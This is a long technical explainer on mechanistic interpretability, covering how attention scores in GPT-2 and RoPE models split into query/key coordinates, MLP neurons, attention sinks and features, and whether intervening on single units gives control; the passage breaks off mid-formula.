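# Linking individual neurons to a language model's behaviour and intervening on them

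## Attention and the three things called neurons

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what the internal parts of a neural network do and how they combine to compute its output. Much of this research concerns language models, which take a text and compute a probability for every possible next piece of it. A language model contains many thousands of small units, each holding a single number at any moment. Researchers have long hoped to find the units behind a particular behaviour and change that behaviour by changing the units, without retraining the model.

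*Visualizing Attention in Transformer-Based Language Representation Models* (Vig, 2019) describes a tool for visualizing attention, the operation that brings information from earlier words to the current one, and applies it to GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released that year. In one visualization, attention faded with distance, and a few units appeared to produce most of the fading. Vig suggested that a person could alter those units to control how quickly attention fades, perhaps so that the model attends to more distant words in a scientific text than in a children's story. The visualization was the only evidence for the link, and Vig left the intervention to future work, so it remained unknown whether such units govern how the model behaves and whether changing them gives a person dependable control.

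### One token through a transformer

GPT-2 is a transformer, as are nearly all large language models today. Its smallest version, GPT-2 small, has 12 layers. It is tiny by current standards, but much research on single units still starts with it because it takes little compute to run and its weights are public. As an example, we can follow the last word of the text "The quick, brown fox jumps over the lazy", which comes from Vig.

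The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector of 768 numbers for each. It adds another vector that encodes the token's position. The sum is the initial state of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position to which every layer adds its output. A layer has two parts, attention and a feed-forward network known as the MLP (multi-layer perceptron). As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, set out in their survey of the field, each layer updates the stream by addition:

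new stream = old stream + attention output + MLP output

Each layer adds to the stream without overwriting it, so the final vector is the initial one plus everything the attention and MLP parts added. Researchers can therefore estimate how much each part contributed. However, the model normalises the vector before each part uses it, and the scaling factor depends on the whole vector. Researchers usually treat that factor as a constant for a given input. This is an approximation, because changing any one unit also shifts the factor a little.

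Attention comes first within the layer. GPT-2 small has 12 attention heads per layer, components that move information to one token position from others. Each head multiplies the residual vector at "lazy" by a learned matrix to get a query of 64 numbers. For "lazy" and every token before it, the head computes a key and a value in the same way, also 64 numbers each. The attention score between "lazy" and one of those tokens is the dot product of the query and the key, divided by the square root of their length:

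score = (q₁k₁ + q₂k₂ + … + q₆₄k₆₄) / √64

An operation called softmax then turns the scores into attention weights. It raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, so that the weights sum to one. Scores of 2, 1 and 0, for example, become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Only the differences between scores matter, so adding the same amount to all three would not change the weights. A token's weight can fall just because another token's score rose.

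These weights, which come from the queries and keys, determine how much information the head takes from each token, and the values determine what that information is. The head averages the tokens' values according to the weights, multiplies the average by one more matrix to get back to 768 numbers, and adds the result to the residual stream at "lazy".

The MLP then transforms the vector at each position independently of the others. After twelve layers, the model multiplies the final vector at "lazy" by an unembedding matrix. This gives one logit, or score, for each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary, and a final softmax turns the logits into probabilities. "Dog" should rank near the top.

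### Three units under one name

Vig uses "neurons" to mean the 64 entries of a head's query and key vectors, which are more exactly called query or key coordinates. Most other papers mean a hidden unit of the MLP. Some also use the word for the 768 coordinates of the residual stream, or residual channels. Barez and colleagues, for instance, write of "neuron axes" in the residual stream too.

The difference matters because of what researchers call a privileged basis. A vector's coordinates depend on the choice of axes. A basis is privileged if some operation in the network treats its axes differently from any others, which gives reason to expect a single coordinate to carry meaning. Without such an operation, one could rotate the axes to any angle and have the same model.

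| Unit | Number in GPT-2 small | What its value feeds into | Privileged by the architecture? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query or key coordinate | 64 per query and 64 per key, in each of 144 heads | The attention scores of its own head | No |
| MLP neuron | 3,072 per layer, 36,864 in all | The residual stream, through the neuron's output vector | Yes |
| Residual channel | 768 | Every later layer, and finally the logits | No |

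Queries and keys have no privileged basis, so rotating both together can change how much each coordinate contributes to their dot product without changing the total. Suppose a head has only two coordinates, with a query of (1, 1) and a key of (3, 1). The products are 3 and 1, which add up to 4. If we rotate both vectors clockwise by 45 degrees, the query becomes (1.41, 0) and the key becomes (2.83, −1.41), so the products are 4 and 0. The total is still 4, but the second coordinate's contribution has fallen from 1 to 0.

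The same holds for a real head. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, note that a model computes exactly the same function if one applies any invertible matrix to a head's queries and the inverse transpose of that matrix to its keys. Wang and Wang (2026), in *Complete Characterization of Gauge Symmetries in Transformer Architectures*, proved that, under generic conditions, a standard attention layer has only this freedom, a similar one for the values, and the freedom to reorder the heads. They also tried such changes on pretrained GPT-2 models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and the outputs stayed the same to machine precision. One could therefore rewrite GPT-2 so that the fading in Vig's drawing spread over all 64 coordinates of the head, without noticeably changing the model's outputs.

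One fair reply is that training produces one particular set of weights, and someone who wants to intervene on that model doesn't need a method that works on any other. Yao and colleagues accept this, but add that a researcher must show that the pattern is stable across training runs before making claims beyond the run studied. A query coordinate may well work for intervening on a given model, but the architecture gives no reason to expect it to.

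Many current models, including Llama and Qwen, differ from GPT-2 here because they use rotary position embeddings (RoPE), which encode a token's position by rotating successive pairs of query and key coordinates, each at its own speed. An arbitrary change of axes would scramble the pairs. According to the derivation by Yao and colleagues, if no two pairs share a speed, the only changes still allowed are rotating and rescaling within each pair. Studying a pair of coordinates therefore makes sense in such a model, but the two coordinates in a pair are still interchangeable.

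Every component of a transformer takes its input from the residual stream through a learned matrix and returns its output through another, so in theory the stream's channels are arbitrary. In practice, large transformers have a few channels with values up to 20 times larger than any other. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) trained models with a fixed random rotation between the residual stream and the layers. These models performed as well as ordinary ones, but the outliers vanished from the stream, so the alignment with single channels seems to be a by-product of training. Elhage and colleagues tentatively attribute it to Adam, the usual training algorithm, which scales its updates separately for each stored weight. Adam treats the query and key matrices the same way, so trained query and key coordinates may also be less arbitrary than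 they are in theory, though the experiments did not test this.

### What an MLP neuron computes

An MLP neuron has a privileged basis because of the nonlinear function at its centre. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, give the form that GPT-2 uses. If x is the normalised residual vector at some position, one neuron does the following:

activation = GELU(w_in · x + b)

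addition to the residual stream = activation × w_out

w_in is a learned vector of input weights, b is a learned constant, and w_out is the output vector, which is the same for every text. GELU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into nearly zero, with a dip to about −0.17 in between. A GPT-2 neuron therefore adds a varying amount of one fixed vector, or does almost nothing.

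The model applies GELU to each neuron separately, so a later matrix generally could not unmix two neurons that were mixed before this step. *GaugeQuant* (2026), a method for compressing models, can fold a rotation of a head's values permanently into the weights. Because of this limit, rotating the MLP's hidden units requires an extra multiplication every time the model runs.

A privileged basis is a reason to look at single neurons, but it doesn't show that they are good units of analysis. Gurnee and colleagues compared five GPT-2 models that differed only in the random seed of their training. For each neuron, they found the neuron in each other model whose activations matched it best over 100 million tokens, then subtracted the match that a randomly rotated set of neurons would give. In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) cleared their threshold, compared with 4.2% in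 GPT-2 small. The threshold is arbitrary, as they acknowledge, but however the results are read, most neurons have no close counterpart in another training run. Many neurons are also polysemantic, which means they respond to several apparently unrelated things. Researchers disagree about how serious an obstacle this is. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), for example, defends the neuron as a unit of analysis.

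Current models mostly use a more complicated neuron. Llama, OLMo, Mistral and Qwen have a gated form called SwiGLU, and Google's Gemma has a close relative. A gated neuron has two vectors on the input side:

addition to the residual stream = Swish(w_gate · x) × (w_in · x) × w_out

Swish is a curve much like GELU. The second factor isn't passed through such a curve, so it can be strongly negative, and then the whole activation is too. Gerstner and Schütze (2025) point out in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* that the same neuron can add its output vector in one context and subtract it in another.

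One neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B, an open model, shows how much this complicates interpretation. Its output vector lies close to the direction for the token "again", so a positive activation makes "again" more likely. In *GLUScope*, Gerstner and Schütze (2026) ran the model on about 20 million tokens. In 67.7% of cases the gate factor was positive and the other factor negative, which makes "again" less likely. In the strongest of these cases the next word was usually some other adverb, such as "meanwhile" or "instead". In another 17.3% of cases both factors were negative, so the activation was positive. The largest activations of this kind came where "again" was a plausible next word, for example after "once". A researcher who had collected only the neuron's largest positive activations would have missed these cases, because the largest came when both factors were positive, and those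 showed no obvious pattern.

"Turning the neuron up" no longer has an obvious meaning as an intervention. Setting this neuron to zero would make "again" more likely in some sentences and less likely in others. The sign is also partly a convention, because reversing the signs of both w_in and w_out leaves a gated neuron's behaviour unchanged. Negative values can't be ignored either, because *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a recent model with gated neurons, have most of their influence at the two extremes of their range.

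### Correlation, cause and control

Suppose that a unit is active whenever a model refuses a harmful request. Calling it the refusal neuron is a second claim, and saying that turning it up will make the model refuse more is a third. Each of the three claims needs its own evidence.

The observation supports only a claim of correlation. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses refusal as its worked example and sorts the evidence by a scheme from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. If activations predict refusal, information about refusal is available at that point in the model, but the model may not use it. An earlier layer could be driving both the unit and the refusal, in which case changing the unit would not affect the refusal.

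To show that the unit causes refusals, a researcher has to change it and see whether refusals change. This establishes an average effect over the prompts tested, but the model may have other routes to refusal, and the effect may not hold for new prompts written to get round its safeguards. Pearl's scheme has a further level for claims that a different activation would have changed the answer to one prompt. Joshi and colleagues consider such claims largely unverifiable with present methods.

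Controlling a behaviour through a unit requires more than showing that the unit correlates with the behaviour or causes it. Setting the unit to a chosen value should change the behaviour by a predictable amount, on texts that nobody tried beforehand, with little effect on the rest of the model's behaviour. A unit proven to cause a behaviour may still not provide this control. Barez and colleagues list several reasons, including the "hydra effect", in which other components compensate for the one the researcher altered. Correlation is even weaker evidence of control. Joshi and colleagues cite cases in which a simple classifier accurately predicted a behaviour from a model's activations, but pushing the activations in the classifier's direction did not reliably change the behaviour.

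Papers often do not keep these distinctions clear. In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and judged that about half could be read as stronger than their evidence. They inferred the strength of a claim largely from its verbs, such as "encodes" or "mediates", so the figure reflects wording more than wrong results.

Vig's proposal has an unusual position on this scale. The score is the sum of the products of query and key coordinates, so changing one product changes the score, and no experiment is needed to show this. But the attention weights affect the model's output only through the values they mix, and later layers may not use the difference or may offset it. A drawing of the attention therefore cannot show whether GPT-2 would write anything different if its attention faded more slowly.

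## Splitting an attention score into contributions from single coordinates

Vig's tool includes a display called the neuron view, which shows how one attention head computes its attention weights on one text. The user selects a token, and the display lays out the calculation for that token in five columns, from left to right.

| Column | What it shows |
|---|---|
| Query (q) | The 64 entries of the selected token's query |
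| Key (k) | The 64 entries of each token's key |
| q × k | For each key, the 64 products of matching query and key entries |
| q · k | The sum of those products, one number per key |
| Softmax | The attention weights, after dividing each sum by √64 and applying softmax |

Blue marks positive numbers, orange marks negative ones, and a stronger colour means a larger magnitude. Each product in the third column is exactly what one coordinate contributes to the sum in the fourth. The last column divides that sum by √64, or 8, to give the score, so a product has to fall by 8 to lower the score by 1.

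Vig's example is head 10 in layer 1 of GPT-2 small (the second layer, because numbering starts at zero), with "lazy" selected in the fox sentence. Attention fades with distance, except at the first token, which serves as an attention sink. An attention sink is a token that receives much of a head's attention when the head has little to contribute. The queries of all the other tokens look almost the same, so Vig concluded that the scores are largely independent of the text's content. At a handful of coordinates, the product falls steadily as distance grows, and Vig proposed altering these coordinates.

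The near-identical queries also suggest how the head works. A token's key is the same whichever later token attends to it. If all queries are the same too, the token gets the same score from every later token, so its score can depend on its own position in the text but not on its distance from the attending token. If the score rises by b with each position, then after softmax the weight of a token r positions back is proportional to e^(−br), whichever token is attending. Since GPT-2's input includes a vector for each position, a key coordinate that grows along the text would be enough to produce the fading.

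Content may still matter when the queries are similar, because the keys may depend on the words. A single sentence cannot show whether they do, since each position in it holds only one word.

### Which contributions change the weights

Suppose a token attends to three keys at increasing distances and the head has two coordinates, A and B. The contributions below are already divided by √64.

| | Nearest key | Middle key | Farthest key |
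|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution of A | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Contribution of B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Score | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Attention weight | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Weight without B | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Weight with A halved | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |

Removing B lowers all three scores by 1, so the differences between them stay the same and the weights don't change. Halving A changes the scores to 2.5, 2 and 1.5. Each step away now multiplies the weight by e^(−0.5), or 0.61, instead of e^(−1), or 0.37, so the decay is slower. Removing A would give each key a third of the attention.

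The size of a product is therefore a poor guide. If B contributed 50 to every key, it would dominate the third column of the neuron view and still have no effect on the weights. What matters is how much a contribution varies across keys. For small changes this has a simple formula. Let c be a coordinate's contribution to the score of some key, w that key's attention weight, and c̄ the average contribution over all keys, weighted by attention. If one multiplies the coordinate by 1 + ε, then

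change in w ≈ ε × w × (c − c̄)

For A, c̄ is about 2.58, so increasing A by 10% raises the nearest key's weight by about 0.03. For B, every difference from the average is zero. The formula also shows that variation among keys with almost no weight has little effect, even if it stands out in a drawing.

Adding a fixed amount to coordinate A of every key has no effect on the attention weights, because it shifts all of a query's scores equally. Adding it to coordinate A of the query instead changes each score in proportion to that key's entry, so it can make the decay steeper or flatter.

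An attention sink complicates this result. Suppose the first token of the text is a fourth key with a score of 5, none of which comes from A. It receives 64% of the attention, and the other three keys share 36%. Halving A still slows the decay among those three, but it also lowers their scores relative to the first token, whose weight rises to 86%. The head then spreads its attention more evenly over the three keys but gives them only 14% in total. To slow the decay without this side effect, one would have to make A's contributions to the three scores more even without lowering their overall level relative to the first token's score.

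### Other coordinates with the same scores

The numbers for A and B also depend on the axes in which the model happens to store its queries and keys. Applying any invertible matrix Λ to a head's queries and its inverse transpose to the keys changes no score, as already noted, because the two cancel in the dot product:

(Λq) · (Λ⁻ᵀk) = qᵀΛᵀΛ⁻ᵀk = q · k

Such a change can swap the roles of A and B. The contributions in the table could come from a query of (1, 1) and keys of (3, 1), (2, 1) and (1, 1), leaving out the division. If we rotate all four vectors counterclockwise by 45 degrees, the query becomes (0, 1.41) and the keys become (1.41, 2.83), (0.71, 2.12) and (0, 1.41). Coordinate A now contributes 0 to every key, and B contributes 4, 3 and 2. The scores and weights stay the same, but removing A has no effect and removing B eliminates the decay.

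GPT-2's position vectors do not prevent this, because the model adds them to its input before it applies the query and key matrices. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) proves that sinusoidal position vectors, which are added at the same point, do not reduce this freedom. *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (Li, 2026) calls the raw entries of the query and key matrices "gauge artifacts", a term from physics for quantities that depend only on the choice of description.

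Some of what Vig saw does not depend on the choice of axes. Fading attention is a property of the weights, and identical queries remain identical under any change of axes. However, the number of coordinates that carry the score does depend on the axes. If all queries were exactly the same vector, one could choose axes so that this vector lay along one of them, and a single coordinate would then carry the entire score.

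Measures based on the scores themselves avoid the problem. To decide whether two keys are interchangeable, Yao and colleagues use the average squared change in score when one replaces the other, over the queries that actually occur. They contrast this with the cosine similarity of the keys, which a method for saving memory uses for the same purpose. Cosine similarity can change with the axes even though the model computes the same function.

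### Rotary pairs and their frequencies

In a model with rotary position embeddings (RoPE), the angle by which a pair of coordinates turns is the pair's fixed frequency θ times the token's position, in queries and keys alike. In the dot product, only the difference between the two angles remains. Wu, Liu and Jadbabaie (2026), in *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage*, write one pair's contribution to the raw score at distance r as

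a cos(θr) + b sin(θr)

where a = q₁k₁ + q₂k₂ and b = q₁k₂ − q₂k₁, calculated before the rotation. The contents of the two tokens set a and b, and the distance does the rest. In the standard version, the fastest pair turns by 1 radian per token, so it completes a turn about every 6 tokens. The slowest turns by roughly 1/10,000 of a radian per token and needs about 60,000 tokens.

The pair is also the natural unit because moving a whole passage a few tokens later in the text doesn't change the pair's contribution, though it can change each coordinate's. After rotation, each coordinate's product contains a term that depends on the sum of the two positions. The two coordinates' terms are equal and opposite, so they cancel when the products are added.

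RoPE still allows rotation and rescaling within each pair of coordinates. Some newer models allow fewer changes. Qwen3, for example, normalises each query and key and multiplies every coordinate by a learned gain before rotating it. According to *WUSH-KV* (2026), if the gains stay fixed, the only changes that generally remain are sign flips of whole pairs. A flip affects the query and the key together, so every product keeps its value. In such a model the split into coordinates is no longer arbitrary, although the extra position term remains.

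Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024), in *Round and Round We Go! What Makes Rotary Positional Encodings Useful?*, examined how Gemma 7B, an open model from Google, uses the 128 pairs in each head. A pair's contribution cannot exceed the length of its query part times the length of its key part, so they averaged these lengths over ten Shakespeare quotations. The slowest pairs had by far the greatest lengths at every layer. The model also made some use of the fast pairs, mainly in the first and last layers. Two of the 16 heads in the first layer relied on the fast pairs noticeably more than the others did. Both heads attend by position alone, with each token attending to itself in one head and to the token before it in the other.

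Barbero and colleagues also explain how such a previous-token head can work. If all keys are identical and the query is the key turned by one step, they line up at a distance of exactly 1. For the fastest pair, the contribution as a fraction of its maximum is 0.54 at distance 0, 1 at distance 1 and 0.54 at distance 2. But it rises again to 0.96 at distance 7, where the pair has almost completed a turn. A pair that turns half as fast contributes −0.99 there, so combining the two removes the false match. It therefore takes several pairs together to produce the head's pattern.

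Barbero and colleagues dispute the common view that RoPE is useful because it makes attention fade with distance. The scores do tend to fade if every entry of the queries and keys is equal, but if the entries are random draws from a normal distribution, the expected score is zero at every distance. A head whose attention fades with distance in a RoPE model must therefore have learned queries and keys that produce the fading, and it may produce it differently from a head in GPT-2. Li compared the strongest previous-token heads of seven models and found rotation-like structure in the three that use RoPE, but not in GPT-2 or the three others where position enters outside the queries and keys. The two groups did not overlap, though seven models is a small sample.

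#### What the slow pairs do

Barbero and colleagues suspect that the slowest pairs carry information about meaning, because these pairs barely change with distance. Wu and colleagues object that a slow pair still encodes distance, only more gradually. They argue that training favours frequencies that match the distances relevant to the data, and they prove in a simplified setting that the best frequency is π/W when those distances extend up to W tokens. They also trained small models on artificial sequences made of blocks 32 to 2,048 tokens long. As the blocks grew, the average frequency the models used fell, staying close to 3.02 divided by the block length. *AdaRoPE* (2026) shows a similar shift towards slower pairs as the relevant window grows from 1 to 512 tokens.

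The two accounts may apply to different parts of the range. *LeRoPE* (2026) cites later work that found that a band of pairs with large lengths emerges early in training. In that work, removing the rotation from the even slower pairs below the band did little harm, so the slowest pairs seem to matter little for position. Pairs within the band could still encode distances of hundreds or thousands of tokens.

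The fast pairs go largely unused at long distances. Chiang and Yogatama (2025) offer an explanation in *The Rotary Position Embedding May Cause Dimension Inefficiency in Attention Heads*. When the relevant text could be anywhere in a long document, a fast pair could have turned to almost any angle, so it cannot reliably raise the right key's score. Chiang and Yogatama trained a toy attention head to retrieve values from random subsets of keys. With RoPE, the fast coordinates shrank and removing them barely affected the loss, but neither was true without RoPE. They also looked for the fewest query coordinates that would preserve each head's output on long question-answering prompts, using versions of Llama, Qwen and OLMo with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The fast coordinates again mattered less on average. Experiments that disable coordinates in heads that retrieve distant text also suggest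 that the fast ones matter less.

Two practical problems can distort such measurements. First, the length of a query pair means little on its own, because a model could double it and halve the key pair without changing any score. The "energy" that Wu and colleagues use avoids this by multiplying the two lengths, then averaging the square of the product. But it measures only size, so a slow pair could have a high energy while adding nearly the same amount to every key's score. Second, Bayram (2026), in *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, warns that many models pair coordinate 1 with coordinate 65 of 128, and so on, so the first 16 stored coordinates are not the 16 fastest.

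### Averaging over texts and separating position from content

Vig's example uses one sentence, while Barbero and colleagues averaged over ten quotations. The number of texts needed depends on what is being measured. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, Wu and colleagues found nearly the same distribution of energy over frequencies for general instructions as for school mathematics problems, which suggests that a modest sample can describe a model's overall use of frequencies. A few texts may still not be enough to identify the coordinates that make one head's attention scores fall with distance. A simple check is to choose the coordinates using half of the texts and test whether their contributions also fall with distance in the other half.

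The texts also need to be long enough. A pair that turns by 1/10,000 of a radian per token turns less than one degree over 128 tokens, so short passages cannot show how the pair behaves across a long document.

The choice between averaging the signed contributions and averaging their squares also matters. In the signed average, contributions that depend on particular words tend to cancel, leaving a curve that shows the effect of distance. In the random example from Barbero and colleagues, this curve is flat at zero, even though the contributions on any one text can be large. Squares do not cancel, so their average shows how strongly the model uses a coordinate, but not whether it favours near or distant tokens. Controlling decay requires the signed curve and the spread around it, which shows how much the words matter.

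Separating the effect of position from that of content requires putting the same words at different positions. Urrutia, Salas and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers*, do this by shuffling the vectors from which a head computes its keys. On a given input, the head is positional if each position keeps its score, and symbolic, meaning that it responds to content, if the scores move with the vectors. They proved that a head can come close to being both only if its scores are nearly equal for all keys.

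Urrutia and colleagues applied a version of the test to Gemma 2 2B and four other models. For Gemma, they used a text of 256 statements about which colour each person likes, followed by a question about one person, and swapped blocks of the text. Symbolic heads relied on slow pairs and positional heads on moderately fast ones. The fastest pairs scored high on both measures, with almost uniform attention. This only partly matches the self-attending and previous-token heads in Gemma 7B, which use the very fastest pairs. The difference may arise partly because they averaged the attention within each block, which would smooth out a pattern that changes from one token to the next.

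The test can't be applied directly to Vig's head, because the vectors that enter a head in GPT-2 already contain their positions. Shuffling them moves the positions along with the words, so the test would count every head as symbolic. Adapting it would require shuffling the words before the model adds its position vectors, then running the model again. In layer 1, this would still separate position from words imperfectly, because layer 0 has already mixed information from earlier words into each vector. But averaging each coordinate's contribution at a given position over many shuffles would show how much of the fading comes from position itself, and the variation between shuffles would show how much comes from the words.

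## Tracing an attention pattern back to MLP neurons

The 3,072 MLP neurons of layer 0 add their outputs to the residual stream before Vig's head in layer 1 computes its queries and keys. One can therefore trace an attention pattern back through the queries and keys, whose coordinates are arbitrary, to MLP neurons, which have a privileged basis.

### From a neuron to a later head's scores

Suppose that a neuron in an earlier layer has activation aᵢ at token i, so it adds aᵢ × w_out to the residual vector xᵢ. Before the head uses xᵢ, the model normalises it: it subtracts the mean of the entries, divides by their standard deviation σᵢ, and applies a learned gain and shift. Gurnee and colleagues describe a standard simplification, which merges the gain and shift into the head's own weights and subtracts the mean from every output vector in advance. Only the division by σᵢ remains:

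qᵢ = W_Q xᵢ / σᵢ + b_Q

kⱼ = W_K xⱼ / σⱼ + b_K

W_Q and W_K are the head's query and key matrices, and b_Q and b_K are learned constants called biases. Since xᵢ is a sum, the neuron's part of the query is W_Q w_out multiplied by aᵢ / σᵢ. If the neuron is active at the attending token i, it contributes this much to the score with token j:

query side: aᵢ / (σᵢ√64) × (W_Q w_out) · kⱼ

If it is active at token j instead, it contributes

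key side: aⱼ / (σⱼ√64) × qᵢ · (W_K w_out)

If it is active at both, adding the two expressions counts their joint effect twice.

On the query side, the neuron changes one token's scores with all keys. As with a single coordinate, this redirects the token's attention only to the extent that the change varies from key to key. On the key side, the neuron raises or lowers one token's score with every later token, depending on the later token's query. Both contributions are complete dot products, so they do not depend on the axes chosen for the head's query and key vectors.

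The queries in Vig's head are nearly identical, so the fading must come from the keys. Gurnee and colleagues found "position neurons" in GPT-2, mostly in layers 0 to 2, whose activation depends on a token's position and hardly at all on the words. If the activation of such a neuron in layer 0 increased with position, and its W_K w_out pointed in the same direction as the head's shared query, attention would fade with distance. Position neurons are therefore candidates, and one could rank them with the key-side formula. But GPT-2's position vectors also reach the head directly through the residual stream, and they may cause much of the fading without involving any neuron.

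The formulas hold σ fixed, although a neuron with a long output vector can change it noticeably. They also count only the direct path, which leaves out any effect a neuron in layer 0 has on a head in layer 5 through the heads and neurons in between. In a model with RoPE, the formulas need a rotation that depends on the distance between the two tokens, so the same neuron could raise a score at one distance and lower it at another.

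### Neurons that switch a head off

Gurnee and colleagues used a version of the query-side formula to look for neurons that control whether a head does anything. The attention sink here is a special marker at the beginning of the text. The marker can attend only to itself, so its value vector is the same for every prompt and carries no information about the text. A head also adds little to the residual stream when it attends to the marker. In the median head of their GPT-2 medium model, the norm (length) of this addition was 19.4 times smaller than the average for other tokens.

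*Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) treats the first token's value as zero and derives

head output ≈ (1 − weight on first token) × output without the first token

The factor in brackets scales the head's output. Suppose three ordinary tokens each have a score of 1 and the first token has a score of 2. The first token receives 48% of the attention, so the factor is 0.52. If a neuron raises the first token's score by 3, that token receives 95% and the factor falls to 0.05. The head still divides the rest of its attention equally among the three ordinary tokens, but its output is a tenth as large.

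To find neurons with this effect, Gurnee and colleagues computed a number for every pair of a neuron and a later head:

h = (W_Q w_out) · k_first

where w_out is scaled to length one and k_first is the first token's key. If h is positive, activating the neuron should increase attention to the first token and quieten the head. If h is negative, it should do the opposite. The number is only a first filter, because it ignores how much the neuron changes the scores of the other keys.

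They therefore tested promising neurons by path ablation, which removes a unit's contribution from the input of one component but leaves it in place elsewhere. For head 0 in layer 5 (L5.H0), the highest-scoring neuron in layer 4 was number 3594 (L4.3594). They removed its contribution to the head's input at a random sample of tokens from the second half of the context. Where the neuron had been active, attention to the first token fell and the norm of the head's output rose, so L4.3594 is an attention deactivation neuron. Layer 5's attention comes directly after layer 4's MLP, so no other component could have carried the effect.

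Gurnee and colleagues show five more pairs of neurons and heads, including some in which the neuron activates the head. Three of the five pair head 8 in layer 15 with different neurons from layer 14. Several neurons can therefore control the same head, and changing only one of them might make little difference. The experiments also measure effects only as far as the head's output, so they do not show whether the model would have written anything different.

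Such switching may let a head do almost nothing except on particular inputs. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) describes a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that attends to the first token by default and becomes active when the previous token is an apostrophe. The paper calls attending to the first token an "approximate no-op", meaning that the head leaves the residual stream almost unchanged. The paper does not trace the switch to an MLP neuron, and no MLP neuron could control the switch, because no MLP comes before the first layer's attention.

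### How the first token becomes a sink

A deactivation neuron works only if the first token's key differs from the others in some consistent way. In GPT-2, the difference comes mainly from the token's position. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, expand the score into four terms, by multiplying out the two parts of the query and the two parts of the key. Two of the terms contain the key bias. They are the same for every key, so they cancel in the softmax. Ignoring normalisation and the division by √64, this leaves

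(W_Q xᵢ) · (W_K xⱼ) + b_Q · (W_K xⱼ)

The second term is the same whichever token is attending, and it is unusually large for the first position. The first layer's MLP turns the position vector of position 1 into a signal with extreme values in residual channels 138, 378 and 447. Later heads have large weights on those channels, and these weights align the first token's key with the query bias.

Ran-Milo and colleagues tested this explanation on GPT-2 small with 300 texts of natural language, mathematics and code, each cut to 40 tokens. They measured the attention from tokens in the second half of each text to the first position, averaged over all heads except those in the first three layers and the last layer.

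| Change to the model | Attention to the first position |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Setting the first token's embedding to zero | 0.561 |
| Replacing the first position vector with the second | 0.017 |
| Swapping the MLP-processed signals of positions 1 and 2 | 0.035 |
| Setting all query biases to zero | 0.251 |
| Zeroing the key weights for channels 138, 378 and 447 | 0.367 |
| Zeroing the key weights for three random channels | 0.563 |

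Attention to the first word depends heavily on its position and hardly at all on which word it is. Without the query biases, 45% of the attention to the first position remains, so other parts of the model must also contribute. Ran-Milo and colleagues treat the first layer's MLP as a single block and do not identify which of its neurons produce the signal.

Their account also suggests that when a deactivation neuron with a positive h activates, it works like a temporary increase in the query bias. The bias steadily pulls attention towards the first token because it lines up with that token's key, and the neuron lines up with the same key. This is an inference from two studies of different GPT-2 models, and neither tested it directly.

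#### Sinks in newer models

Llama and Qwen models have no fixed position vectors, so their sinks must form in another way. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traced the process to one or two early layers, and in Llama 2 7B to the MLP of the second layer. Each neuron in that MLP is gated and computes Swish(w_gate · x) × (w_in · x). For the few tokens that become sinks, usually including the first, the gate's input is large enough that Swish barely changes it. In the neurons responsible, w_gate and w_in also lie along nearly the same line. The activation is then roughly proportional to the square of the input's projection onto that line, so a large projection produces a huge activation.

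Large output weights send the result to a few residual channels, where it can exceed typical values by several orders of magnitude. These "massive activations" persist until a late layer cancels them. At each layer in between, normalisation divides the vector by a scale that the outliers dominate. This shrinks the other entries to almost zero, so the normalised vector is nearly the same for every text. A head can therefore learn to give the token a fixed key and attend to it when the head's output would not be useful.

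Researchers disagree about whether the outliers are essential to the sink. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces both to a single layer and presents the sink as a consequence of the outliers. Sun and colleagues found that rearranging the normalisation removed the outliers but not the sinks, so a model can develop sinks without outliers. The outliers may still produce the sinks in models with the usual arrangement.

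Models also differ in how much they depend on these outliers. In *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025), Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues set the outliers to zero where they first appeared and measured perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts text. On Wikipedia articles, perplexity rose from 5.1 to nearly 9,000 in Llama 2 7B but only from 4.9 to 5.3 in Falcon 2 11B. Replacing the outliers with their average value did no harm in either model, so they seem to work as constants. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) tested a learnable sink meant to take over from the first token, but in several heads the first token still received much of the attention, and the final design omits the learnable sink. Anyone who wants to intervene on a sink has to trace it separately in each kind of model.

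### Scores as sums over pairs of features

Attention sinks are an easy case because the sink's key is the same in every text, whereas most attention depends on the content of both tokens. If the normalisation is held fixed, any attention score is exactly a sum of terms, one for each pair of a component at the query position and a component at the key position. The components are earlier neurons, earlier heads, and the token and position vectors. A head in layer 5 of GPT-2 small comes after 15,360 MLP neurons, so each score has about 236 million pairs of neurons. That is far too many to read, and many of the neurons are polysemantic.

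Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, replace neurons with features. Their method, developed at Anthropic, uses sparse autoencoders. These are separately trained networks that approximate a residual vector as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. Each dictionary vector is a feature, which researchers label by looking at the texts where it is active. If feature m has activation aₘ and vector fₘ, and the query and key are in different places, the score becomes

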